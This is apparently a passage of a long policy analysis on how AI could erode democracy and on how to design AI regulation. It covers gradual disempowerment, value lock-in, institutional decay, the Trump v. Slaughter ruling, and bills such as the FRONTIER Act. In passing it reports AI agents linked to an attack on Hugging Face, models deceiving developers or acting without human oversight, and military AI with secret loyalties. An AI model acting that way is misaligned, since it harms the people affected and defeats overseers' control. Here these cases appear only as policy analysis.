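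In their account, the process starts when firms replace workers with AI because it is cheaper. Wages shrink as a share of the economy, so the government comes to depend on taxing AI profits instead of people's earnings. It then has less reason to pay for schools or listen to voters. AI also takes over more of policing, which makes protests easier to predict and stop. As AI drafts and interprets more of the law, the law becomes too complicated for most people to follow. Each change may look like an improvement, since crime might fall and public services might get faster even as citizens lose influence.

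Voters might try to stop this by making the government share out the profits of AI. Kulveit and colleagues reply that this moves the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend on the government for their income and it would no longer need their taxes. A country could refuse to automate, but it would risk falling behind rivals that did not. They conclude that citizens' loss of influence could become "effectively irreversible", and that it could happen even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

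The evidence is mostly by analogy, because no country has yet tried to remain a democracy while needing hardly any of its people to work or serve in the army. States that live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens more easily than states that live on taxes, and Kulveit and colleagues expect income from AI to have a similar effect. But Norway was a democracy when it found oil and remains one. Haber and Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, followed countries over many decades and did not find that reliance on oil and minerals generally promotes dictatorship. The theory also has trouble explaining pensioners, since few of them work or serve in the army, yet politicians court them because they vote. Its defenders can answer that the state still depends on pensioners' working relatives.

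Nor has the main economic change clearly happened. Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that the share of American output paid to labour stayed around 60 per cent for over a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for assuming that AI progress continues uninterrupted while people lose their influence. During a slow decline, people would still have votes, courts and unions for many years, and could use them to interrupt it. The theory holds only if people fail to notice the decline in time, or if every country that acts loses out to its competitors.

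Governments could start tracking AI's influence now. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring the share of output that comes from AI, the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and how complex legislation has become. They are less hopeful about limiting AI's influence, and expect limits to serve mostly as stopgaps without international coordination. They say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing gradual disempowerment.

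### Rulers whose aims never change

Dictatorships have usually ended for human reasons, such as the ruler dying, the heirs quarrelling, or officials ceasing to believe in the cause. General Franco ruled Spain for 36 years, but the country held free elections within two years of his death in November 1975.

In *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that AI able to do everything people can do would prevent these endings. A regime could record its aims in detail, in a document or as an AI system that understood them. It could store identical copies in many places and compare them regularly, restoring any altered copy from the rest. AI officials would not age, and the regime could test them against the original aims before giving them power. When something new came up, the officials could consult an unaltered copy about what the founders would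 have wanted.

A regime could preserve digital information very effectively by copying it. If each of three copies has an independent 1 per cent chance of being corrupted between checks, at least two will be corrupted about 0.03 per cent of the time. With five copies, the chance that most are corrupted falls to about 0.001 per cent. More copies and more frequent checks can make the risk as small as the regime likes. If the regime also had unrivalled economic and military power, Finnveden and colleagues think it could pursue its aims for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

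The calculation covers only independent accidents. If the founders described their aims badly, every copy would contain the same mistake, and comparing the copies would not reveal it. Preserving the aims also doesn't guarantee staying in power. The economist Robin Hanson, in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, argues that even a power that ruled Earth for a very long time would not rule forever, because it would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. But even 100 years of such rule would outlast nearly everyone alive today.

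A more useful objection concerns rivals on Earth. A reader of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* asks whether values would persist if several AI institutions with conflicting values existed at once. They might not, since one institution could defeat another or have to compromise with it. Lock-in of the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe therefore needs either one dominant power or an agreement among the main ones. The essay estimates a chance of over one in three that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, will start within ten years, and it expects many new ways of making a regime persist to follow quickly. These are personal judgements about technology that does not exist. Of the dangers to democracy considered here, lock-in has the least direct evidence and would do the most lasting damage.

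### Courts, universities and the press

Hartzog and Silbey, who teach law at Boston University, are concerned with uses of AI that are already common. They define an institution as the shared norms and purposes behind a field such as law or journalism, rather than a particular court or newspaper. For example, newspapers check facts and print corrections because telling the truth is a norm of journalism, and they lose legitimacy when they stop.

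Hartzog and Silbey argue that AI damages democratic institutions in three ways. It erodes expertise, because people who hand difficult work to a machine lose their skill and have less to teach their successors. It cuts decisions short by removing the moments when people would have stopped to reflect or argue. And it isolates people, who consult a system instead of a colleague. If a court's clerks use AI to summarise cases and draft opinions, the court may clear its backlog, but in ten years its new judges could be lawyers who have rarely worked through a hard case unaided.

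There is some evidence from medicine for the loss of skill that Hartzog and Silbey describe. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk*, studied four Polish centres where doctors had begun using AI to help find growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In examinations without AI, the doctors' detection rate fell from about 28 per cent before AI was introduced to 22 per cent afterwards. Other changes at the centres could explain part of the fall, and the finding may not apply to courts.

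In June 2023 a federal judge in New York fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had invented. The case shows that AI can harm the legal system, but also that the system can correct the error. The opposing lawyers could not find the decisions, the judge investigated, and other lawyers learned of it. The outcome would have been much more worrying if the opposing lawyers, the clerks and the judge had all relied on the same model and it had repeated the mistake. Courts, newspapers and universities catch errors largely because people check one another's work independently, and they could lose that ability even as AI makes each user more productive.

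These findings fall far short of supporting the paper's claim that AI is "a death sentence for civic institutions". Jotwell's reviewer liked the paper but thought that even people unenthusiastic about AI might find much to dispute in it. Marcus, in *How Generative AI is destroying society*, praises the paper highly but wants the word "Generative" in the paper's title, because he takes the criticism to be about current approaches and not every possible kind of AI. That change would make the claim more modest, but the paper's definition of AI also covers facial recognition and automated content moderation.

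Institutions can also adapt. When companies offered law schools cheap access to legal databases on condition that they trained students to use them, legal academics responded by building free public collections of law, an example the paper cites in its footnotes. Hartzog and Silbey admit that many institutions were slow, expensive and fragile before AI arrived. They also consider a proposal to use AI only where people remain accountable, can verify that it works, and keep the institution legitimate. They reply that staff stop meeting these conditions when they are under pressure to save money or finish quickly. This is often true, but legislators and managers can change the incentives that create the pressure. A court can require clerks to draft opinions before consulting AI, and can stop using AI if the quality of the court's work declines. As with schools that come to depend on AI, the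 damage becomes irreversible only when too few people can still work without it.

### What this harm implies about speed

A permanent loss of democracy is as good a reason for fast action as any other irreversible harm. The case is unusually clear for coups, because the first proof of the danger could be a successful coup. Early rules could also have few drawbacks. If a government decides before buying any military AI that the systems must refuse unlawful orders, it gives up very little and can relax the rule later if it turns out to be unnecessary. Changing whom the systems obey would be far harder once the army depended on them, particularly if the person they obeyed opposed the change.

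Gradual disempowerment and the erosion of professional skill build up slowly, so people have more time to respond. Like other slow harms, they justify early measurement more than an emergency halt. They also justify keeping enough trained people to run a court or a ministry without AI.

The same danger counts against some kinds of fast action. To stop companies from racing, a government might take over all frontier development and run it as a single project. This would reduce the number of developers who could cause an accident, but it would give a handful of officials the sole access to powerful AI that Davidson and colleagues fear. Limiting a dangerous model to approved users has a milder form of this drawback. When the American government did this with Mythos 5 in June 2026, it may have protected everyone else from cyberattacks, but it also gave a small group an advantage. Hanson notices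 a similar tension in the philosopher William MacAskill's proposals for preventing lock-in. They would require a central power strong enough to halt change for a while and limit competition between values, and such a power could impose lock-in itself.

How much a government should worry that AI regulation could lead to dictatorship depends on whether people could recover from one. Suppose putting all frontier development under one office would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2 percentage points but raise the chance of a dictatorship by 3. The plan is worthwhile only if the dictatorship would be less than two thirds as bad as the catastrophe. If the catastrophe were human extinction, many people would accept the plan if dictatorships still ended after a few decades, but far fewer would if AI let the dictatorship last indefinitely. Anyone who expects AI to make irreversible catastrophes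 possible therefore also has to consider whether it would make dictatorship irreversible.

Whether fast action concentrates power depends on its design. A limit on training can bind every developer, including the government, but an order that lets one minister decide who may train a large model gives that minister a new way to reward friends. Even a general limit needs someone to enforce it, and governments are tempted to exempt their armed forces and intelligence agencies, where loyal AI would be most dangerous.

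Building broad safeguards for democracy takes longer. In *The Last Vote*, Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025) propose a six-year programme that begins with two years of pilot schemes. Safety assessments then become compulsory, starting with high-risk uses such as automated political advertising and chatbots aimed at voters. They argue that governments cannot impose comprehensive rules at once, because regulators lack technical skill, companies resist, and rules made without public involvement lack legitimacy. If the United States began such a programme in January 2027, the compulsory stage would start in January 2029, two months after the next presidential election. A rule about whom military AI may obey could come sooner, because the government buys these systems and can write the rule into its contracts. It would still need expert testers to detect secret loyalties in them.

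## What unstable institutions do to each position

AI might damage the institutions that governments use to regulate it. People who want to build these institutions first accept some years of weak protection in return for an agency that will govern AI for decades. This trade-off is worthwhile only if the agency survives its early years and still does its job after a change of government. Fast action also depends on institutions surviving, because somebody has to keep enforcing even a crude limit.

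### How long institutions last

The oldest government bodies for testing frontier AI are about three years old, so nobody knows how long AI regulators last. Constitutions have a much longer record. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) covers 792 constitutional systems in independent states from 1789 to 2006. Their mean lifespan was 17 years. The paper estimates that half of constitutions end by age 18 and only 19 per cent reach 50. A later book by the same authors, *The Endurance of National Constitutions*, puts the median lifespan at 19 years.

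At a constant annual risk of about 3.8 per cent, half of all constitutions would end within 18 years. The actual risk varies with a constitution's age and location. About 7 per cent don't last two years, and the average lifespan is 32 years in Western Europe but about 10 in Africa.

Elkins and colleagues argue that the main threat to a constitution is a leader who wants more power than it allows, and that wars and other crises increase the temptation to break the rules. Such a leader may back down if enough people resist. Otherwise the leader can amend or replace the constitution. In their statistical model, which accounts for wars, coups, wealth, ethnic divisions and other factors, an easily amended constitution has a 70 per cent chance of lasting 50 years, compared with 13 per cent for one that is hard to amend.

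This is encouraging for people who want AI laws that governments can revise. But some of these constitutions survived by loosening their limits on power. Presidents in Brazil, Argentina and Colombia pushed through amendments that let them run for office again. An AI law that is easy to amend could also stay in force for decades while lobbyists removed all its restrictions.

American agencies are easier to end than constitutions, because Congress can abolish an agency by ordinary statute. The political scientist David Lewis studied how long agencies survive and rejects the popular idea that they are immortal. In 1995, Congress abolished the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first modern independent agency, which had opened in 1887.

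International organisations are often much shorter-lived. Between 1815 and 2005, governments founded 561 that had at least three member states and a permanent office. By 2015, 218 of these (39 per cent) no longer existed. Those 218 had lasted 23 years on average, and about a fifth of them had not reached their tenth year. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's *What Kills International Organizations?* identifies outside shocks as a leading factor in such failures. Governments dissolve major organisations at much lower rates than minor ones, but *The Death of Major International Organizations* still identifies 21 major ones that have ceased to exist since 1815.

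Technical and scientific organisations are also less likely to shut down than others, while security organisations are more likely to. A body that set common methods for testing AI models would therefore have a better chance of surviving than one that policed limits on military AI.

### Democracy in 2026

*Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), which uses V-Dem's expert ratings, found that 44 countries were becoming less democratic in 2025, up from 12 in 2005, and 18 were becoming more democratic. Those 44 countries have 41 per cent of the world's population. Only 7 per cent of the world's population lives in liberal democracies, which combine free elections with effective checks on the government.

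The United States matters most for AI because it has the most frontier developers. V-Dem's index of liberal democracy runs from 0 to 1, and the American score fell from 0.79 in 2023 to 0.57 in 2025, about where it stood in 1965. Nord and colleagues no longer class the country as a liberal democracy, a status it had held for over 50 years. The biggest decline was in Congress's checks on the president, which fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in one year. The courts' checks fell much less, from 0.90 to 0.84. Britain joined the list of declining countries in 2025.

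These scores depend on the judgement of experts, who may share political views. The researchers reassess elections only in election years, so the American score for 2025 reflects the 2024 election, which they considered free and fair. They published the scores in March 2026, before the midterms in which the opposition won both chambers of Congress. That result suggests American voters can still change who oversees the president. But an AI agency created in 2025 would have relied on protection from a Congress that rarely questioned the executive.

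### Trump v. Slaughter

The standard way for American legislators to make a regulator outlast a president used to be to create a commission whose members served long terms and could be removed only for good cause. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), for example, has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and the law allowed a president to remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". The Supreme Court upheld this protection in 1935, in Humphrey's Executor v. United States.

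In March 2025 Trump fired both of the FTC's Democratic commissioners. According to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Slaughters Humprey’s Executor* (2026), their termination letters cited none of the statutory grounds for removal and said only that their service was "inconsistent with the Administration's priorities". One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, challenged her removal in court, but on 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against her six to three and overruled its 1935 decision in *Humphrey's Executor*, as Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains.

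The majority held that the constitution gives all executive power to the president, so the president must be able to fire anyone who leads an agency and uses that power. Its examples of executive power include issuing binding rules for private parties, judging cases inside the agency and suing in federal court. A strong AI regulator would do all of these. Congress could still create one and set its duties by statute, but it probably could not stop a president from replacing the people in charge.

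Suppose such an agency opened in January 2027 and needed eight years to mature. It would work under at least one new president, from January 2029, and possibly another from 2033. Each could appoint a head who stopped enforcing the rules. The staff might stay and preserve their expertise, but their position is also less certain than it was. The Court did not decide whether presidents can directly remove lower-ranking officers, and the Congressional Research Service thinks the ruling may affect civil service protections.

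On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court sided with a Federal Reserve governor whom Trump had tried to fire. Bomboy (2026), in *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director*, describes the ruling as narrow because it rested on the administration's failure to let her argue her case. The Congressional Research Service reads it as also upholding the governors' protection from removal, because the Federal Reserve has a "distinct historical tradition". On either reading, the ruling would do little to protect a new AI agency, which would have no such history.

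One argument for the decision in Slaughter is democratic. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the power of removal keeps officials "accountable to the President, and the President to the people", according to Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump’s dismissal powers*. If AI companies captured an independent regulator, voters would have no direct way to remove its members, but they can now elect a president who will. The dissenting justices replied that the ruling unsettles more than a century of practice and does not explain why only the Federal Reserve should escape it.

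Congress still has some ways to limit a president's control. It can require the Senate to approve an agency's leaders, set a minimum number of members for any decision, or require a large majority of members to agree. But these rules are better at stopping an agency from acting than at making it act. If a five-member AI commission needed four votes to block a model, a president could disable it by firing two members and leaving their seats empty. If the law instead barred companies from releasing a model until the commission approved it, empty seats would hold up every release, and the companies would press the president to fill them.

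The Court also left some room for agencies that exercise "no part of the executive power". Congress might therefore be able to protect a scientific body that tests models with companies' consent and publishes the results, much as Britain's AI Security Institute does. But a body that forced companies to hand over their models would probably be exercising executive power, so Congress may not be able to give a tester both independence and the power to compel access.

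### Two risks at once

An invented example shows how the danger from AI and the fragility of institutions combine. Suppose an institution needs eight years to mature. Each year there is a 2 per cent chance of irreversible AI harm and a 3 per cent chance that the institution breaks down. The chance of reaching maturity with neither is

(0.98 × 0.97)⁸ ≈ 67%

Now suppose the government adopts a crude measure, such as giving one minister the power to stop any developer. This halves the risk of irreversible harm to 1 per cent a year. But it raises the risk of breakdown to 4 per cent, because the minister can also use the power against opponents. The chance of reaching maturity with neither is now

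(0.99 × 0.96)⁸ ≈ 67%

The measure makes almost no difference, because the combined effect of small yearly risks is roughly their sum, which is 5 per cent with or without the measure (2 + 3 or 1 + 4). The chance of success would rise to 69 per cent if the measure raised the risk of breakdown to only 3.5 per cent, and fall to 61 per cent if it raised that risk to 5 per cent.

Only someone who thinks the two failures are equally bad can decide by adding up the risks. Without the measure, the eight years have about a 13 per cent chance of ending in irreversible harm and a 20 per cent chance of ending in breakdown. With it, the chances are about 7 and 27 per cent. A person who fears human extinction would accept that exchange, but a person who mainly fears a permanent dictatorship would not.

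The calculation also assumes that nobody can repair a breakdown. The table shows the chance of reaching maturity without irreversible harm if people can.

| After a breakdown | Without the crude measure | With the crude measure |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can repair it | 67% | 67% |
| People repair half of all breakdowns at once | 75% | 79% |
| People always repair it, but the eight years start again | 83% | 91% |
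| People always repair it at once, losing no time | 85% | 92% |

The more often people can repair breakdowns, the better the crude measure looks, because it lowers the risk of permanent harm while raising the risk of harm that people can often undo. If people repair half of all breakdowns, lowering the yearly risk of irreversible harm by one percentage point is worth raising the risk of breakdown by up to two percentage points. Restarting the eight years does little harm in this example, though it would do more if the danger from AI were growing quickly.

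Slightly under half of past democratic declines in V-Dem's data ended in full recovery, so the second row may be the most realistic, although an agency's failure differs from a democracy's decline. Nord and colleagues describe ten countries currently recovering. Brazil and Poland are among five that reversed the decline before democracy broke down, while Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia restored democracy after a breakdown. But Zambia has since slipped back into what they call electoral autocracy, and Poland's new government has had difficulty undoing what the previous one did.

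A crude measure can also make breakdowns harder to repair. Suppose people could normally repair half of breakdowns, but only a quarter once the minister controls the whole AI industry. The chance of success is then 72 per cent with the measure and 75 per cent without it.

### What people conclude from instability

Unstable institutions lead people to four different recommendations. Some say governments should act now, while their institutions still work. Others would deny strong powers to any government that might abuse them. A third group sees building institutions as more urgent, and a fourth would rely on bodies outside the state or on several countries at once.

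#### Act while institutions still work

A government that can pass and enforce a law today may be unable to do so in five years, which is a good reason to act now against near-term dangers. If institutions have a 10 per cent chance of breaking down each year, and a limit on AI ends when they do, the limit has an 81 per cent chance of still being in force after two years but only 35 per cent after ten. It would probably last long enough to deal with the swarm of agents that Amodei feared, but probably not long enough to deal with slow damage to schools.

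Institutions can decline quickly. Nord and colleagues calculate that a fall as large as the recent one in the American score took more than four years in Hungary under Viktor Orbán and about a decade in India and Turkey. A legislature that expects such a decline may not have eight years to build an agency. But the speed of decline also makes it risky to pass a law that the next government could use against its opponents.

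The best measures for this purpose leave a benefit even if the institutions later fail. If a government stops a developer from publishing a model's weights for a year, and software companies use that year to repair the flaws the model could exploit, their software stays safer after the limit lapses. A licensing office leaves much less behind if it fails. The recommendation is strongest if the danger is near, the institutions still function, and the measure does most of its good quickly.

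#### Deny strong powers to a government that may abuse them

Slaughter makes this recommendation more persuasive in the United States, because any power that Congress gives to an AI regulator is now, in practice, largely a power of the president. Congress would find it difficult to take that power back. Justice Gorsuch pointed out in a separate opinion that a president would probably veto a bill that reduced presidential power over regulation, so Congress might have to override the veto. Legislators who trust the current president therefore also have to consider how the next few might use the power.

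This argument is weak because it assumes that a government without new powers would have none to abuse. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law to stop Anthropic's models. A statute that specified which models officials could stop, and on what evidence, might leave less room for abuse than export law did, but it would have to replace the existing powers over AI companies, not just add to them.

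Denying the government powers over AI leaves decisions about dangerous models to company executives, whom voters cannot remove. A strict limit on government power is still the better choice if officials can pick their targets in secret, courts rarely stop them, and the country would struggle to recover from an abuse. Such a limit is harder to justify when it would block a general rule, such as a duty on every developer to report serious incidents, because a president gains little from enforcing a rule like that.

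#### Build more urgently

Instability makes building an institution quickly more valuable, up to a point. In the invented example without the crude measure, cutting the time to maturity from eight years to six would raise the institution's chance of reaching maturity from 67 per cent to 74. If the yearly risk of breakdown were 10 per cent, the same cut would raise the chance from 37 per cent to 47. If the risk were 40 per cent a year, the chance would rise only from 1 per cent to 4, and the effort would be better spent on something else.

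Building an institution quickly can also weaken it. Elkins and colleagues found that constitutions last longer in democracies when the public ratifies them, through a referendum or an elected convention, and they think wide agreement gives people a reason to defend the rules. AI agencies may not work the same way. But if officials saved the two years by skipping consultation and ignoring the opposition, and this raised the annual risk of breakdown from 3 to 5 per cent, the chance of success would fall to 65 per cent. Hurrying is worthwhile only if the annual risk stays below about 4.6 per cent.

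Some delays are safer to cut than others. A government can pay higher salaries, buy computers in advance or borrow testing methods from another country without losing anyone's support. It cannot easily shorten the time testers need to gain experience, which is part of what Ord called serial depth. Building urgently makes most sense when a lack of money is holding the agency back, the main parties support it, and the yearly risk of breakdown is serious but not overwhelming.

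#### Rely on several countries or on bodies outside the state

Suppose three countries each have a 3 per cent yearly chance of losing their AI regulator. Each has a 78 per cent chance of keeping its regulator for eight years. If the risks are independent, the chance that at least one regulator survives that long is 99 per cent. But a war or an economic crisis can hit all three countries. If one percentage point of each country's yearly risk comes from a shock that ends all three regulators at once, the chance that at least one survives falls to 92 per cent. Independence is doubtful when 44 countries are becoming less democratic at the same time.

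The institutes that remain open must also be able to test new models. Britain's institute was working normally in September 2026, yet Mythos 5.1 went into use without being tested there. If one country closes its institute, others can preserve the knowledge of how to test AI, but they cannot so easily replace the authority of the country where the developers are based.

The same problem affects treaties and international agencies. *When is Withdrawal from International Organizations Deadly?* uses data on withdrawals from 1815 to 2014 and finds that an organisation can often survive the loss of one member, though several departures increase the risk that it will dissolve. The departure of a region's dominant country can even prompt reforms that strengthen the organisation. An AI agency might therefore survive an American withdrawal, but most frontier developers would then be outside its rules.

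Private auditors, universities and campaign groups do not need government permission to study a model that anyone can buy. They can keep working and publish what they find even when a regulator's new head loses interest. But they cannot make a company stop, and a hostile government can target them too. Nord and colleagues found that repression of civil society had worsened in 30 of the 44 declining countries.

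Spreading the work in these ways is most useful if the main danger is that one government stops monitoring. To also replace a failed regulator, the other countries would need legal authority over the developers, for instance because the companies sell models or run data centres there. A company that wanted to keep its customers in those countries would then have a reason to obey their regulators even if its own government had stopped enforcing any rules.

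## Rules that act early and can still be corrected

A government can act quickly and build institutions at the same time, unless an early limit uses up a scarce resource that the institutions also need. Sometimes doing one makes the other easier.

### Where speed and institution-building compete

In the United States, proposals to pause AI and to create an agency compete for the House's few free days. Drafting a bill can be quick. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a forum post, notes that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan took seven weeks to turn a 269-page discussion draft into the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill to oversee frontier AI developers. Getting a vote is harder. In mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of those 11 bills had reached the House floor.

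They also compete for political support. The July version of the bill would have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo audits or report incidents. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names laws in California, New York and Illinois as the targets. A quick federal law could therefore have weakened institutions that states had already begun to build. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trahan proposed letting stronger state laws stand, but had not released the full text by the end of the month. The tech industry wants a single national standard, so the bill may lose some support because of the change.

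Skilled testers are scarce too, and a hurried licensing scheme could take them away from testing.

In other cases, pursuing one aim helps achieve the other. A pause can give an agency time to hire, provided it does hire, and incident reporting requirements can help train its staff.

The FRONTIER Act would create both a power to suspend dangerous models and a source of expert advice, but the advice would come later. The Commerce Secretary could suspend a model from the day the bill became law. A new Commerce office would have 180 days to write rules for licensing independent assessors, and the largest developers would have up to a year after the first licence to hire one. They might therefore not have assessors for about 18 months, even if the office meets its deadline and licenses an assessor at once. At the rate of progress that Shah reported in May, AI's ability at cyber tasks would grow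 about 14-fold in that time. The Secretary's first orders would be based on less expert advice than later ones, which is a good reason to limit how long they last.

Several designs are meant to combine early action with later correction. They differ in what triggers them, who decides, how the decision is reviewed, and how they fail.

### If-then commitments

In *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, describes commitments by developers to have certain safeguards in place if a model gains a certain dangerous capability, and to delay the model if those safeguards are not ready. One of his examples is the ability to guide a novice through making a weapon of mass destruction.

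People who disagree about AI can often agree on such a promise without first settling whether models will ever have the capability. Those who doubt it expect the promise to impose little burden, while those who fear the capability get a limit before it arrives.

A voluntary promise takes effect when a model fails the company's own tests. The company's executives decide whether it has, and no outsider has to review their decision. The promise fails if the company rewrites it, as Anthropic did with its pause pledge.

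The FRONTIER Act would turn part of this into law. Developers with revenues above $50 million that had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years would have to publish their risk thresholds, follow their own policies and hire an auditor every year. They could change their policies, but would have to publish a justification for any significant change within 30 days. Breaking the rules could cost $1 million a day.

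In an audit of this kind, the auditor checks whether a company kept its promises, not whether the promises were good enough. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that only "very large" developers, with at least $10 billion in AI spending and revenues above $5 billion, would face an assessor who judged whether their safety practices were adequate. A smaller developer could promise as little as the Commerce Department's minimum rules allowed and still pass its audit.

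The assessors would also find the bill's standard difficult to apply. It treats a catastrophic risk as acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh it. That judgement requires a probability of catastrophe, which nobody knows how to measure well.

### Duties to report and audit

States have moved faster than Congress on reporting. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. When it was still a bill, The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law* reported that it would require large developers to publish safety policies, report incidents within 15 days and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires incidents to be reported within 72 hours. Illinois SB 315 requires independent audits from 2028. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that California will soon start to approve and oversee organisations that verify AI risks.

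These duties depend on the size of the developer or model, so they bind companies before anyone has found a danger. The developer first decides whether an event counts as a reportable incident, and state lawyers can sue if they disagree. Mistakes in such laws are fairly easy to correct, because a legislature that asked for the wrong information can ask for something else.

Reporting rules fail when nobody can act on the reports. The Progressive complained in April that California would learn of an AI catastrophe 15 days after it happened and that no government body would have the power to respond.

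A company also can't report an incident before detecting it. If the law required a report of the Hugging Face attack, the reporting period would have started only when OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents. A 72-hour deadline would have expired on 23 July, ten days after the attack ended, and a 15-day deadline on 4 August.

A less obvious gap in the FRONTIER Act is that its 72-hour reporting duty doesn't cover a test result showing that a model could help make a weapon. The duty covers only stolen model weights, loss of control, actual catastrophic harm and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. An independent assessor might see and report the test result at a very large developer, but at other large developers it might reach the government only in a summary of risks from internal use, which developers would have to send every three months. Congress could close the gap by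 adding dangerous test results to the list.

### Powers to suspend a model

A standby power lets officials do more than read reports. Legislators grant it in advance, and officials may use it only when a stated condition is met. Representative Ted Lieu, who introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives with Nathaniel Moran, argues that "[e]mergencies are the wrong time to invent procedure".

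Neither American bill is close to becoming law. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the other bill was still in the Homeland Security Committee in late November, though Lieu hoped to pass it before this Congress ends in early January.

Anthropic's leaked draft bill is a third design. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that under the bill, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt a model.

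The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, test a model, and require a company to reduce a serious risk or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

| Design | Trigger | Who decides | Review | Main weakness |
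|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Present or impending risk of over 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage | Commerce Secretary | Hearing in the department, then a federal court once the order is final | The Secretary can ignore a warning |
| AI Kill Switch Act | An incident outside testing | Homeland Security Secretary | Petition to the Secretary, or appeal to a federal court | The order comes after the incident |
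| Anthropic's draft | Imminent risk of similar size | Federal judge, at Commerce's request | A judge decides before the model stops | The first response may be slow |
| EU AI Act | Breach of duties, or serious concern about a risk after an evaluation | European Commission | EU courts | It cannot stop development abroad |

To help correct mistakes, the Commission can first hold talks with the company and, if the company offers to reduce a risk, make that offer binding. This could make a company's voluntary if-then commitment enforceable. But the Commission's influence over foreign developers comes from its control of the European market, so it has much less influence over a model that a company uses only in its American offices.

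The Kill Switch Act would require companies to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down their systems, even if the government never ordered them to use it. This would make a release easier to reverse, which was worth far more than a temporary hold in the earlier numerical example. However, the bill covers companies that offer a system through a hosted service or something similar, so it might not apply to a company that only published a model's weights, even though published weights are the hardest to recall.

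Its emergency orders also have no expiry date. A company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. The request would fail if the Secretary did not answer within five days. Adding an expiry date would have little downside, because the Secretary could issue a new order if the danger persisted.

Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that the company's draft would not let the government block a model that might kill only a few people, or one that helped with fraud. The FRONTIER Act uses the same thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, though it also covers theft and extortion by a model acting without human oversight. High thresholds are defensible for a power to suspend a whole model, as long as other laws can deal with smaller harms. The objection is more serious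 for Anthropic's draft, because the draft would stop every other federal body from suspending a model.

### One dangerous test result under two procedures

Suppose an independent assessor finds that a model already on sale can give novices unpublished information that helps them with a biological weapon. The assessor concludes that this poses an imminent catastrophic risk, but the developer disagrees.

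Under the FRONTIER Act, the assessor has to warn the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order, which has to identify the model, describe the danger and state what would get the order lifted. The Secretary would normally give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem first, but may skip this if the danger is too urgent. If the Secretary receives the warning on day 3 and issues the order the same day, Congress receives a copy by day 6.

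The developer has until day 13 to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. If both sides use all their time, the decision comes on day 43. The Secretary must show the developer the evidence and bears the burden of justifying the order. The provisional order lapses on day 48 unless the Secretary has replaced it with a final one, which requires a written finding. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the current facts.

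A federal court can review the evidence only after the final order. In this example, the model is off the market for at least 40 days before a judge can consider whether it is dangerous, although the developer can bring a constitutional challenge sooner. A provisional order as short as the 18-day controls on Anthropic's models could easily end before any court reviewed the evidence for it, so for short suspensions the main protections are the department's own hearing and the notice to Congress.

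Now suppose there is no such law, and a president orders the developer to withdraw the model under a power that courts do not review. The order can take effect the same day, needs no stated reasons and has no end date. The developer has to work out what would satisfy the government and negotiate with it.

This is close to what happened to Anthropic in June. Ramzanali and Lenhart write that informal negotiations ended both those controls and separate White House pressure on OpenAI to limit the release of its next model.

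If the danger is real, the executive order is not much faster than the provisional order, because the Secretary can also act on the first day. The difference is much larger if the alarm is false, because the provisional order lapses within 45 days and the Secretary cannot issue another on the same facts, while the executive order lasts until the president loses interest or the company makes a concession. If the developer fixes the flaw, it can ask the Secretary to lift the provisional order, and the Secretary must answer within 14 days.

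The Secretary must publish final orders, with secrets removed, so that other developers can learn what the government considers too dangerous and future officials can see how their predecessors judged the evidence.

One advantage of the executive order is that it can cover a danger legislators did not foresee, such as one that builds up over many incidents, whereas the FRONTIER Act counts only deaths and damage from a single incident.

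### Staged licences

A staged licence lets a company release a model to a small group, then to larger ones as evidence accumulates. A regulator decides whether the results of each stage are good enough to move to the next, and the company can appeal. American legislators would probably have to pass a statute to create one, since Trump's June order ruled out mandatory licences.

The size of each stage determines what the regulator can learn. Suppose a model seriously harms one user in 10,000. A trial with 1,000 users has less than a 10 per cent chance of revealing even one case. To have a 95 per cent chance, the trial needs about 30,000 users. If the model harms one user in a million, the trial needs about three million users, which makes it more like a general release.

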